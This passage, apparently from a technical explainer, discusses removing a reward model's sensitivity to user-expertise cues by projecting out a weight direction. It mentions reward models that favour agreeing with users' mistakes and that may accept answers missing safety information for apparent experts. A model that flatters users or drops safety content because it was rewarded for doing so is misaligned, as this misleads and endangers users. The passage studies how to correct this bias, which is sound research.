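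In principle, a developer could adapt the first method to user cues. They would take the difference in h between the plain and full answers for a beginner, then subtract the same difference for an expert. Multiplying the resulting vector by w gives the interaction, which is how much the cue changes the margin between the two answers. Removing that vector's direction from w would remove the interaction for this example, and removing the average direction over many questions might reduce it more generally.

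But this would also stop the reward model from favoring plain wording for beginners who need it. It would be better to target the difference between the plain and incomplete answers, since the user's apparent expertise shouldn't make missing safety information more acceptable. This edit would work only if the reward model represented plain wording and missing content separately. Fein and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to remove agreement with users' mistakes, because their edits also made reward models less likely to accept correct suggestions.
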